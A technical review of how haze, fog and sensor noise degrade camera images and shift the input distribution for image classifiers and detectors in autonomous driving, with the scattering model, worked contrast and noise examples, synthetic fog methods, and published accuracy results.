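# Haze and noise as distribution shift for image classifiers in autonomous driving

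## Image classifiers in driving and the meaning of distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use classifiers on camera images to identify traffic signs, tell whether a light is red or green, and distinguish a truck from a pedestrian in the lane. Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled photographs taken mainly in clear weather. Cars also drive in haze, fog and poor light. Haze is the scattering of light by particles in the air, which fades distant objects, and fog is its dense form. Poor light makes noise, the random error in pixel values from the camera, more visible. A hazy or noisy picture of a stop sign therefore differs from the pictures the network was trained on, although the sign is the same. Researchers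 call this a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use.

### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier gives each class a probability and chooses the class with the highest. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) trained three networks to sort German, Belgian and Italian traffic signs into broad categories by colour, shape and content. On clean German pictures, the best conventionally trained network reached an accuracy of 0.994, or 82 mistakes in 12,570 pictures.

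Those pictures each show one sign, but a camera on a moving car records a whole street, so a program has to find the sign first. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) lists what a car must detect (other cars, pedestrians, traffic lights, road signs and fixed objects) and describes the program that does this, an object detector. A detector determines whether objects of certain classes are present and draws a rectangular box around each one, so classification is only part of its task.

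Much of the research on driving in bad weather tests detectors, and their score, mean average precision (mAP), is harder to interpret than accuracy. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation. A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and it must exceed a threshold, often 0.5. The evaluation program ranks all predictions by confidence and, at each confidence level, computes precision (the share of predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

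Bolya and colleagues count six kinds of error that can lower a detector's mAP: naming the wrong class, misplacing the box, doing both at once, reporting the same object twice, reporting an object where there is only background, and missing an object altogether. If fog cuts a detector's mAP by a third, that figure alone doesn't show whether the detector mislabeled trucks as buses or missed them. A classifier that receives a cropped picture of a sign can only make the first kind of mistake. Detection results are therefore indirect evidence about classification, especially in fog, where missed objects probably account for part of the loss.

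### The training distribution and three ways to leave it

Learning theory treats labeled training pictures as random draws from a joint probability distribution p(x, y), where x is a picture and y is its correct label. The distribution gives the frequency of every combination of picture and label. It depends on everything about how the data were assembled, including the camera, the country, the weather and the share of stop signs among all signs. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets.

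Test accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on new draws from the same p(x, y). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often assume that training, test and operating data all come from the same distribution, the "closed-world assumption". Test accuracy can mislead when this assumption fails. When Atif and colleagues added strong synthetic noise to the German signs, one of their conventionally trained networks fell to about 12.5%, the rate of random guessing among eight categories. The 0.994 measured on clean images did not predict performance on noisy ones.

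The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the picture, and p(x|y) is the distribution of pictures with a given label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the standard kinds of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night, and they list unexpectedly heavy fog and cameras that produce blurred pictures among the causes. In **label shift**, the mix of labels p(y) changes but each class looks the same as before. For example, a car that leaves the city for the motorway passes fewer stop signs,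 but they look the same. In **concept shift**, p(y|x) changes while the inputs stay the same. If a government gave an existing sign a new legal meaning, pictures of it would look the same but the old label would be wrong.

Covariate shift does harm even though the right answer for each picture is unchanged, because real networks fit p(y|x) only where they had plenty of training pictures and extrapolate elsewhere. Unfamiliar inputs would not harm a classifier that had learned p(y|x) for every possible picture. The harm from pure covariate shift therefore comes from what the network has learned, and more varied training could in principle repair it.

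### Haze that fades a sign and fog that hides it

Whether haze is covariate shift depends on how thick it is. In light haze, the red ring of a speed-limit sign turns pinkish and the digits go pale, but people can still read "30". The pixel values differ from those in the training set but the correct label is the same, so this is covariate shift or very close to it.

When fog is so thick that the camera records only a pale disc, the shift is no longer purely covariate. On a clear day, a pale disc without digits is almost certainly a blank disc or the back of a sign. In dense fog, the same pixels might come from a 30 sign, an 80 sign or a blank disc, so p(y|x) for this image changes from near-certainty to a spread over several labels. Even a perfect classifier could do no better than pick the most probable label, and it would often be wrong.

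Many formal treatments don't cover this case because they assume a fixed function that gives each input exactly one label. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead treats the label as drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the input. A fixed function is then the special case in which one label has all the probability. Clear pictures of signs come close to this special case, unlike pictures taken in dense fog.

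If a foggy picture resembles nothing in a clear-weather training set, there is no earlier p(y|x) to compare with, so p(y|x) cannot have changed. This arguably describes most foggy pictures, but it makes little practical difference. Whatever the shift is called, the classifier is limited by whether the picture still determines the label, which a blank grey rectangle does not.

How far an image can fade before the object in it is hidden has to be measured. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, suggest using people as the reference. They had about 2,000 participants recognise cars in altered pictures and estimated, for each of eight alterations, a "human-tolerated range" within which people's decisions do not suffer. They argue that a machine's answers should not suffer within that range either. For pictures overlaid with frost, the range for correct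 recognition ran up to 0.84 on a scale of visual change where 0 means no visible loss. If people can still name the object, the picture must still contain enough information to identify it. That information may also remain when people fail, because a program might use contrast too faint for the eye. The eight alterations included reduced contrast and camera-like noise, but not fog.

Object detection results provide some evidence that dense fog removes the information needed to identify objects. In *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, Chaar and Weidl (2026) added synthetic fog of several densities to a driving dataset. In very heavy fog, training a detector specifically for that density raised recall from 0.076 to 0.232, but the detector still missed more than three quarters of the objects. Many of them were most likely no longer visible, although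 imperfect training could account for some of the misses.

Real fog usually comes with changes in lighting, traffic and scene content, as *FogDrive* (2026) observes, and without a matching clear picture of the same place. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) reports fewer people and vehicles per picture in a dense-fog test set from Zurich, and attributes this to fog keeping traffic off the road. In the object counts of Mahin and colleagues, trucks make up between 4 and 5% of the labelled objects in the clear-weather training pictures and about 14% in the foggy ones. These two sets come from different collections, so fog may not be the whole cause, but the share is only about 6% in rainy pictures from the same collection as the foggy ones. Label shift therefore tends to accompany changes in weather. A network trained on pictures with few trucks will tend to classify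 ambiguous vehicles as cars, which causes more errors in fog where trucks are more common.

For this reason, many researchers use corruptions, which are synthetic degradations applied to clean test images at a set severity. The scene and the labels stay fixed, so any loss of accuracy comes from the degradation. However, synthetic fog may not look like real fog.

### Weather, camera noise and attacks

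Haze and noise affect an image at different stages. CV-HAZOP, the safety checklist that Hu and colleagues use, divides machine vision into light sources, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer and the algorithm. Haze is part of the medium, while noise comes from the observer, here the camera, and would be present even on a clear night.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, similarly sort naturally occurring shifts by origin. Environment noise comprises snow, rain, fog and sunlight. Sensor noise covers random pixel errors of three statistical types (uniform, Gaussian and impulse), and object noise covers changes in an object's scale, shape, orientation or motion. They use "noise" for any disturbance, though in imaging the term usually covers only the sensor group. They do not list haze, but it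 plainly belongs with fog. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by visibility, with fog below half a kilometre and haze above two kilometres.

These categories overlap. Li and colleagues list motion blur under object noise in a table but use it to illustrate sensor noise in a figure. Rain or ice on the lens is caused by weather, but Atif and colleagues count it among camera failures because it affects the camera itself. The category also doesn't predict how much a given noise degrades performance. In tests by Li and colleagues, one camera-based detector scored an mAP of 29.8 on clean images, 27.31 with synthetic sunlight and 2.07 with synthetic snow, although sunlight and snow are both environment noise. The categories are useful mainly for identifying where a remedy would have to act.

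All of these shifts happen without anyone intending them, whereas in an adversarial attack someone searches for the change to the picture that does the most harm. In the digital version, the attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the picture x, choosing δ to make the model's error as large as possible while keeping its size below a limit ε so that people will not notice it. Three standard digital attacks cut the same detector's mAP from 29.8 to between 2.59 and 8.30. An attacker can also use natural-looking effects such as shadows or haze, so appearance alone does not distinguish an attack from a natural shift. The difference is that an attacker selects changes that exploit the network's weak points, while fog occurs independently of them. For fog, it therefore makes sense to ask how often it occurs and how often the classifier then fails. For an attack, the worst case within the limit is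 a better measure than these frequencies.

### What an average leaves out

Frequencies have a trap of their own. Suppose that a sign classifier is right 95% of the time on clear pictures and 60% of the time in fog, and that 3% of driving takes place in fog. These are invented numbers, but a small foggy share is realistic: *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) remarks on how rarely real fog occurs. Average accuracy is then

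0.97 × 95% + 0.03 × 60% = 93.95%

which is barely a point below the clear-weather figure. In fog, meanwhile, the error rate has gone from 5% to 40%, eight times as high, and the 3% of driving done in fog produces about a fifth of all the errors. If the classifier failed on every single foggy picture, the average would still be 92.15%.

Choosing between models by average accuracy can lead to worse performance in fog, when a driver most needs help. A second model with 96.2% accuracy in clear weather but only 30% in fog would be chosen because its average, 94.21%, is higher.

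Published results show the same effect. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tested whole driving systems and changed one factor at a time. Their accuracy fell by 6.86% when dry weather changed to rain and by 84.63% when autumn changed to spring. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors only on clear daytime pictures. The detectors' mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell by at most 3% in real fog and by 50 to 63% at night. Averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, the detectors kept between 69 and 80% of their clear-weather score, which is less than they kept in fog and more than they kept at night.

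The reassuring fog score is an average over four object classes, weighted equally. For YOLO11m, one of the five detectors, this average rose slightly in fog, from 0.682 to 0.688, even though the pedestrian score fell from 0.639 to 0.573. The bus score rose from 0.623 to 0.693, but the test set contained only 23 buses.

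## How haze and noise change a camera image

Some of the light that reaches a camera through haze comes from the object, and it weakens on the way because particles in the air scatter part of it aside. The rest is airlight, which is daylight that the haze scatters into the camera. As an object gets farther away, its own light fades and the airlight increases, until the object disappears into a pale background. Noise arises later, when the camera turns the light into numbers.

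### The scattering model

Suppose that light travels a distance d from a sign to a camera, and consider a thin slice of air of thickness dr along the way. If light of brightness L enters the slice, the particles in it scatter a fraction β dr out of the line of sight, so the light loses βL dr. The same particles scatter some daylight into the line of sight. When the haze is uniform and daylight falls evenly along the path, every slice adds the same amount, which we can call βA dr. The net change is

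dL/dr = β(A − L)

so L moves towards A from whichever side it started. Solving the equation with L = J at the sign gives the brightness I at the camera:

I = tJ + (1 − t)A, with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness the camera would record without haze. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera unscattered. A is the colour and brightness of the airlight at infinite distance, which in practice is the brightness of the sky at the horizon. The attenuation coefficient β is the fraction of light lost per metre over a short path, so thicker haze has a larger β. In a colour image, the equation holds separately for red, green and blue at each pixel. The transmission varies from pixel to pixel because distance does.

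The model goes back to the German meteorologist Koschmieder (1924), in *Theorie der horizontalen Sichtweite* ("theory of horizontal visual range"). Middleton (1950), in *The Attenuation of Contrast by the Atmosphere*, credits him with the first reasonably satisfactory theory of the distance at which objects on the ground remain visible. Koschmieder's own equation gave the brightness of a black object, for which J = 0 and I = (1 − t)A. The exponential loss of light was already known as Bouguer's law. Computer vision researchers use the general form, and most classical dehazing algorithms estimate t and A, then solve for J.

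The effect on contrast follows by subtraction. For two points at the same distance, such as a digit and the white panel around it,

I₁ − I₂ = t(J₁ − J₂)

The airlight cancels, so haze multiplies the difference in brightness by t. Since t falls exponentially with distance, doubling the distance squares t. If haze leaves half the contrast at 30 m, it leaves a quarter at 60 m.

### Visibility and the contrast of a sign

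Weather services report visibility rather than β. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) uses a quantity called the meteorological optical range, which WMO's *Measurement of Visibility* defines as the length of air that reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Setting t = 0.05 in the model gives

visibility = −ln(0.05)/β ≈ 3/β

A visibility of 100 m therefore corresponds to a β of about 0.03 per metre. Fog is usually defined as visibility below 1 km, which means a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

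The 5% threshold is a convention for the contrast at which an observer can just recognise a black object against the horizon. Koschmieder proposed 2%, and WMO lists other proposals from 0.77% to 20%. In air with a β of 0.03, visibility ranges from 54 to 162 m depending on the threshold, so β is safer than visibility for comparing studies.

Take fog with a visibility of 100 m and a sign with light parts at pixel value 200 and dark parts at 40, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). With A = 220, the model gives these values:

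| Distance | t | Light part | Dark part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fog | 1 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 m | 0.74 | 205 | 87 | 119 |
| 25 m | 0.47 | 211 | 135 | 76 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 216 | 180 | 36 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 219 | 211 | 8 |
| 150 m | 0.01 | 220 | 218 | 2 |

At 50 m the fog has removed more than three quarters of the contrast. Almost all of the loss comes from airlight brightening the dark parts, while the light parts have hardly changed. The same effect turns a red ring pink, changing its red, green and blue values from 200, 40 and 40 to 216, 180 and 180. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to go from 100 m to 50 m from the sign, and the sign's contrast rises from 8 to 36 in that time.

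Haze can reduce relative contrast much more than it reduces the difference in brightness. Middleton defines contrast as the difference between object and background brightness divided by the background brightness. For light digits on a dark panel, that ratio is 160/40 = 4 in clear air and 36/180 = 0.2 at 50 m in haze. The difference shrinks by a factor of about 4.5, but the ratio shrinks by a factor of 20 because haze also brightens the background.

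An airlight of 220 is realistic for some daytime fog but not all. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) measured airlight in more than 2,000 real daytime pictures of fog. The average airlight in the red and green channels, converted to the 0–255 scale, was about 218 in one collection and 163 in another. With the darker airlight, the sign in the example would look greyer, but the differences in the last column would be the same.

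When visibility is 100 m, a person or a classifier may still be unable to read a sign less than 100 m away. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that Koschmieder's inverse relation between visibility and β works only where someone can see an ordinary object from tens of kilometres away. They reject it for viewing distances of hundreds of metres when the object looks much larger than the finest detail the eye can resolve. They also distinguish detecting an object from clearly identifying it. This distinction matters for classifiers because a dark truck may still stand out as a shape at a distance where the digits on a sign have blended into their background.

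### Why fog is grey and haze can be blue

The size of the particles in the air determines whether an object's colour changes evenly. According to Middleton, the radii of fog droplets range from less than 1 to more than 100 micrometres. Most are larger than the wavelength of visible light, so they scatter all colours about equally. Haze particles average 0.3 to 0.4 micrometres and scatter blue more than red. In measurements that Middleton reproduces, β was nearly the same for red, green and blue when visibility was below 1 km, but higher for blue in clearer air.

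Visibility distance alone does not identify the kind of air in a camera image. Middleton warns that industrial haze or forest-fire smoke can cut visibility to half a kilometre and still scatter blue light more strongly, so each colour channel needs its own β. For fog, one β is usually enough. In the two image collections that Mohamed and Huang analysed, the average red, green and blue values of the airlight differed by less than 1% in one and about 4% in the other.

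### Noise from counting photons

A camera sensor measures light by counting. Photons hit a pixel and free electrons, and the camera reads out the accumulated charge. Photons arrive at random, so two exposures of the same unchanging scene give slightly different counts. This is shot noise, and it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. A Poisson count with mean N has a standard deviation of √N, so the relative error is

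√N / N = 1/√N

A pixel that detects 10,000 photons has a typical error of 100 photons, or 1%, while one that detects 100 photons has a typical error of 10, or 10%. The relative error is larger in the dark because the signal shrinks faster than the absolute error.

The electronics add read noise when they convert the charge to a voltage and then to a number. It has many small causes, such as heat in the circuits, and a Gaussian distribution with mean zero describes it well. Its size does not depend on how much light arrived. For a pixel with true brightness x, the two kinds of noise combine into a simple rule that *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) uses to describe its prototype cameras:

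variance = λ_read + λ_shot · x

The two constants depend on the camera and its settings. For one camera, the developers found them by taking 100 pictures under identical conditions and plotting the variance against the mean. The rule also shows that read noise matters most in dark pixels. Suppose that read noise has a standard deviation of 5 electrons. In a pixel with 10,000 electrons, the total error is √(10,000 + 25), or just over 100, so read noise makes no visible difference. In a pixel with 10 electrons, the total error is √(10 + 25), or about 6, which is more than half of the signal.

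*Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) also lists two smaller sources of noise, banding and quantisation, which matter mainly in dim scenes. Banding consists of faint horizontal or vertical lines, and quantisation noise is the rounding error from storing brightness as a whole number.

Impulse noise replaces a few scattered pixels with black, white or some other unrelated value and leaves their neighbours unchanged, whereas shot noise and read noise alter every pixel slightly. Defective sensor pixels and errors in data transmission cause impulse noise, so more light does not reduce it.

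### Dim scenes and high gain

A camera collects few photons at night, so it brightens the picture with gain, which multiplies the signal before storage but does not increase the number of photons collected. Suppose a grey area should have a pixel value of 120. In daylight the camera collects 10,000 electrons there and multiplies by 0.012, which gives 120 with an error of 1.2. At night it collects 100 electrons and multiplies by 1.2, which gives 120 with an error of 12. The area has the same average brightness in both images, but it looks grainy in the night image. A longer exposure would collect more photons, but on a moving car it would also blur the picture.

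Pais, Faccio and colleagues (*Making the Discrete Continuous*, 2026) tested how few electrons a pedestrian detector needs. They converted raw photographs (the sensor's values before any processing) to electron counts, randomly thinned out the counts and converted them back. This produces a darker picture with the right noise for that light level. The detector's mAP fell from 30% at an average of 1,000 electrons per pixel inside the person's box to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and below 3.5 electrons it detected nobody. The test covered detection rather than classification, and darkness and noise both contributed to the drop because the researchers did not raise the gain to compensate for the lower light.

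Pais and colleagues found no such decline on the real photographs, where performance stayed roughly constant across light levels. They cut the photographs into slices containing 9,650 labelled instances of people, with some people appearing in more than one slice. Fewer than 100 of these instances averaged below 100 electrons, too few to measure the drop. Noise probably accounts for some of the loss on the synthetic pictures. When they matched the gain to that of real dark photographs, pictures with correct noise gave scores closer to those from the real photographs than pictures they had only dimmed.

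### What the camera's processing does to noise

In the raw data, the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at its neighbours, and pixel values are proportional to the number of photons. The camera's image signal processor usually converts the raw data into an ordinary colour picture before a classifier receives it, and each step of the conversion changes the noise.

Each pixel on a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, and the camera's processor fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicking. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) points out that this interpolation correlates the noise between neighbours and leaves alternating pixels with different noise levels. A random error at one red pixel becomes a small reddish blotch. The processor then applies a tone curve that brightens shadows and amplifies their noise. In-camera denoising removes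 some of the grain, often along with faint texture, and compression can add blocky patterns. *ELVIS* (2025) leaves these spatially correlated artefacts out of its noise model because they are specific to each camera's processor.

Noise that is simple to describe in the raw data becomes "very complicated at the end of the pipeline", according to *NODE* (2019). Many tests of classifiers add independent Gaussian noise to finished photographs, which is easy to do and repeat, but no camera produces quite that kind of noise. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) instead adds noise to the raw data and then runs a simulated processor with varying settings. Noise is also much harder to remove after processing than before it, according to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024).

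### Broad changes and fine grain

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness varies across an image. The gradual brightening of the sky towards the horizon has a low spatial frequency, and the edges of small digits have high spatial frequencies.

On a flat sign facing the camera, t is practically constant, so haze shifts the average brightness towards A and multiplies every variation around that average by t, which weakens broad and fine detail equally. Across a whole street, t falls with distance, so haze also adds a pale veil that thickens gradually towards the horizon. The veil has mostly low frequencies, so it adds no fine detail except where its brightness jumps at the outlines of objects that stand in front of something much farther away.

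Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel is white, meaning that it is equally strong on average at all spatial frequencies. Most of the variation in a photograph is in broad areas of light and dark, and little is in fine detail, so noise obscures thin strokes and textures long before it hides the outline of a truck. Demosaicking and in-camera denoising remove some of the finest grain, so the noise in finished pictures is blotchier than white noise.

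Averaging reduces noise but not haze, whether a program averages blocks of pixels or many frames from a stationary camera. For example, averaging blocks of 16 pixels with independent noise cuts the noise to a quarter.

Haze and noise are worse together than either alone, because haze reduces the contrast of the sign but not the noise the camera adds. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 pixel values, the contrast of the example sign is 40 times the noise in clear air, 9 times in haze at 50 m and twice in haze at 100 m. Stretching the contrast afterwards multiplies the noise by the same factor, so the ratio does not improve.

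### Rain, snow, glare and drops on the lens

Other weather effects differ from both haze and noise. Raindrops and snowflakes are large enough for the camera to record individually, as streaks or spots that cover small parts of the scene and move between frames. Very distant rain merges into a veil much like haze, but the WMO advises more care in relating visibility to transmission in rain and snow than in fog. Glare from a low sun or a headlight can drive pixels of different brightness to the maximum value of 255, and processing that picture afterward cannot recover the differences. A drop on the lens bends and blurs light from objects at any distance over one region of the picture, and stays in place between frames until it runs off or a wiper removes it.

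### Making a hazy picture from a clear one

Researchers can also use the scattering model to add haze to a clear image. Given the distance d to the scene at each pixel and chosen values of β and A, a program computes t = exp(−βd) and mixes the clear image with the airlight in the proportions t and 1 − t.

Adding synthetic fog to a picture requires the distance to each point in the scene, which is difficult to obtain. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken with a stereo camera. Comparing the left and right pictures gives a depth estimate with errors and large holes. To correct these, their program divides each picture into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fits a plane to the depth values in each reliable patch. It gives patches without enough good values the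 plane of a nearby patch with a similar colour. The program then computes t and smooths it without blurring the outlines of objects. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 scenes and comes in versions with visibilities of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m.

Small mistakes in simulating fog produce visible errors. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) notes that driving datasets usually store depth along the camera's pointing direction, whereas the fog model uses the full distance that the light travels. For an object 30 degrees off to the side, that distance is 15% greater than the depth. A program that picks A from a cloudless sky makes the fog blue. Sunny scenes also keep sharp shadows that real fog would soften. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the 550 of 3,475 pictures that had an overcast sky and for which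 the program had taken A from an actual sky pixel.

Newer versions estimate distance from a single picture with a neural network, so they work on almost any photograph. Mohamed and Huang compared one such network, Depth Pro, with Marigold-DC, a program that fills the gaps between laser measurements. Up to 120 m, Marigold-DC was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.9 m against 3.9 m. But it placed parts of the sky only 40 to 50 m away, so at a visibility of 150 m, about 40% of the clear sky's colour would show through the fog. Depth Pro placed the sky more than 2 km away, where the fog hides it completely, and its 3.9 m error changes t by only about 8% at that visibility. Mohamed and Huang chose Depth Pro and restricted the airlight to a neutral grey within the range they had measured in real fog. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred their pictures to those of an established method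 93% of the time. These comparisons tested how the fog looks to people, and classifiers may respond to other features.

Fog labels are not comparable between studies. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses the same model and calls a visibility of 300 to 500 m heavy fog, while Mohamed and Huang regard anything above 300 m as mild haze that ordinary cameras can handle. At a visibility of 300 m, the example sign would keep about 60% of its contrast from 50 m away.

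The values of β can also mislead. In *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, Pei, Huang and colleagues made hazy versions of 30,607 everyday photographs with β from 1 to 5. They had no distances in metres, so they used estimated distances on a normalised scale. If the farthest point in a picture has distance 1, a β of 5 leaves 0.7% of its light and a β of 1 leaves 37%. These β values describe the total haze between the camera and the back of the scene, and they can't be converted into a visibility. The fading of an object depends on where it stands in that scene.

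### Where the model fails

The formula t = exp(−βd) holds only if β is the same along the whole path, but real fog drifts in patches and is often thicker near the ground. Over a 50 m path, t is 0.22 if β is 0.03 throughout, but 0.11 if β rises to 0.06 for half the path, so two identical signs at the same distance can look quite different. Some simulators imitate this by varying β in a smooth random pattern. Sakaridis and colleagues argue that uniform fog approximates real fog well, provided that the transmission values are accurate.

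The assumption of even daylight does not hold at night, when street lamps and headlights illuminate some stretches of fog and leave others dark, so no single A fits the whole image. A car's own headlights make this worse because they most strongly light the fog close to the camera, where much of the airlight comes from. With even lighting and a β of 0.03, half of the full airlight A comes from the first 23 m. For night scenes, *AutoWeather4D* (2026) replaces the term (1 − t)A with a sum over all the lamps in the scene. Each lamp's contribution depends on its distance, its beam and the angle through which the fog must scatter its light to reach the camera. At night, the distance at which a traffic light remains visible also depends on its intensity and the other lights around it, as well as on β.

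The model also leaves out multiple scattering. It treats all light that leaves the line of sight as lost, but fog droplets scatter light mostly forwards, and some of it reaches the camera after a second or third deflection. This light arrives from slightly the wrong direction, producing the glow around lamps in fog and blurring fine detail more than the factor t predicts. Simulators can include multiple scattering by solving the full equations for light in a scattering medium, but Mohamed and Huang judge that this takes too much memory and time. Another approach is path tracing, which follows simulated light rays through an artificial scene. *SynFog* (2024) used it to render 500 driving scenes, and because the scenes are computer-generated, no distance data is missing.

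The synthetic recipe also makes the picture too clean unless the researcher adds fresh noise afterwards. In real fog, the camera adds noise after the fog has weakened the contrast. In the synthetic recipe, the clear photograph already contains noise, so multiplying by t shrinks the noise along with the sign's contrast. Suppose the clear photograph of the example sign at 50 m has a noise of 4 pixel values. The sign's contrast remains 40 times the noise in the synthetic version, apart from rounding, while a camera with the same noise level in real fog would record a ratio of about 9.

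## Why a degraded image is misclassified

Haze can cause a misclassification by hiding the details that distinguish one class from another, or by changing them into a form the network never learned to recognise. Training a second network on hazy images helps to separate these causes, because training can teach a network to recognise altered details but can't restore missing ones.

### Residual loss and mismatch loss

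Let a(train, test) be the accuracy of a network trained on one kind of picture and tested on another. The accuracy lost to haze is then

a(clear, clear) − a(clear, hazy) = [a(clear, clear) − a(hazy, hazy)] + [a(hazy, hazy) − a(clear, hazy)]

The two a(hazy, hazy) terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The first bracket is the residual loss, the part of the drop that remains after training on equally hazy pictures. The second bracket is the mismatch loss, the part that such training removes.

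Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification*, published the accuracies needed for this split. They trained VGGNet-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, on everyday photographs in 257 classes. They trained one version on clear pictures and one at each of six levels of synthetic haze, then tested every version at every level. The haze levels are β values on the same normalised distance scale as in their haze-removal study. The clear-trained version scored 81.0% on clear pictures, which gives these results (accuracies in percent, losses in percentage points):

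| β | Trained on clear | Trained on equal haze | Residual loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 3.0 | 54.0 | 75.3 | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| 4.0 | 41.8 | 72.3 | 8.7 | 30.5 |
| 5.0 | 33.0 | 67.8 | 13.2 | 34.8 |

Mismatch accounts for most of the drop at every level, and for almost three quarters of it in the heaviest haze.

The residual loss only estimates how much information the haze destroyed, because it also depends on the network and the training. In the heaviest haze, AlexNet, an older eight-layer network, had a residual loss of 19.6 points, against 13.2 for VGGNet-16 on the same pictures. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gap, because Pei and colleagues, in their study of haze removal, report 51.9% for AlexNet trained and tested on this haze, close to the 52.1% in the other paper.

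Better training also lowers the residual loss. When Pei and colleagues trained VGGNet-16 on all the haze levels together, it scored 69.2% in the heaviest haze, which would cut the residual loss from 13.2 to 11.8 points. The estimate can be too low as well as too high, because haze can destroy detail without changing the accuracy if a network trained on clear pictures never used that detail.

Synthetic haze also destroys less detail than it appears to. Given the transmission t and the atmospheric light A, a program could solve the scattering equation for the clear image, apart from rounding errors. With a scattering coefficient β of 5, rounding reduces the 256 brightness levels to two or three at the back of the scene, but to about 20 halfway there. Some of the residual loss therefore comes from detail that is still in the file but that the network doesn't use.

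The mismatch lowers accuracy much less when the network is trained on hazy pictures and tested on clear ones. The version trained on the heaviest haze scored 72.9% on clear pictures, 8.1 points below the version trained on clear pictures and 5.1 points above its own score on haze. One likely reason is that nearby objects in hazy pictures have hardly faded, so the network still trains on a wide range of contrasts. It had also trained on 1.2 million ordinary photographs before Pei and colleagues trained it on hazy ones.

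The split between residual loss and mismatch loss is less reliable for real photographs, because the hazy and clear pictures rarely show the same scenes. Pei and colleagues collected hazy and clear photographs of 20 kinds of object from the internet. VGGNet-16 scored 98.0% when trained and tested on the clear set and 81.2% when trained and tested on the hazy set, a residual loss of 16.8 points. When trained on the clear set and tested on the hazy set, it scored 62.3%, a further mismatch loss of 18.9 points. However, the hazy photographs may also show smaller or more awkwardly placed objects, so haze may not account for all of the loss.

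### A hazy picture inside the network

A convolutional network, the type used in most of these tests, applies many small filters to the picture. Each filter multiplies the pixels in a small patch by fixed weights w, adds the results and then adds a constant b. The network usually replaces negative results with zero before passing them to the next layer. For a clear patch with pixel values J, the result before this step is

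ΣwJ + b

Under haze that is uniform over the patch, it becomes

t · ΣwJ + (1 − t)A · Σw + b

Filters that respond to edges have positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. If these weights sum to zero, the airlight term disappears and the response to the edge is multiplied by t, but the bias b does not change. Suppose an edge contributes 0.5 and b is −0.2. In clear air the filter's output is 0.3. With t = 0.3 the edge contributes only 0.15, so the sum is −0.05 and the output is zero. The filter then passes no trace of the edge to the next layer, even though 30% of the edge's contrast remains in the image.

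Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Visual Recognition for Autonomous Driving in Real-world Degradations*, compared the outputs of VGGNet-16's early layers on clear and hazy photographs. Haze increased the overall share of positions with zero output. In some channels (a channel is one filter's output across the picture), the share of zeros fell, which they attribute to false responses. Airlight, the light that haze scatters towards the camera, could produce such responses, since a filter whose weights add up to a positive number gives a higher output in haze even where there is no object.

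Liu and colleagues also found that haze changes the correlations between channels in a consistent way, whatever the picture shows. When they plotted these correlations, clear, dark and hazy pictures formed separate groups. The channel outputs themselves did not separate, because the content of the pictures affected them more than the weather did.

Errors in early layers affect all later layers. Pei and colleagues displayed the outputs of successive layers for a few degraded pictures and found that the early layers distinguished objects from their surroundings less well. In later layers, the strongest responses no longer fell accurately on the object. In one picture with synthetic underwater scattering, strong responses appeared in too many places and the network classified a dog as a raccoon. These individual examples illustrate the process but do not show how common it is.

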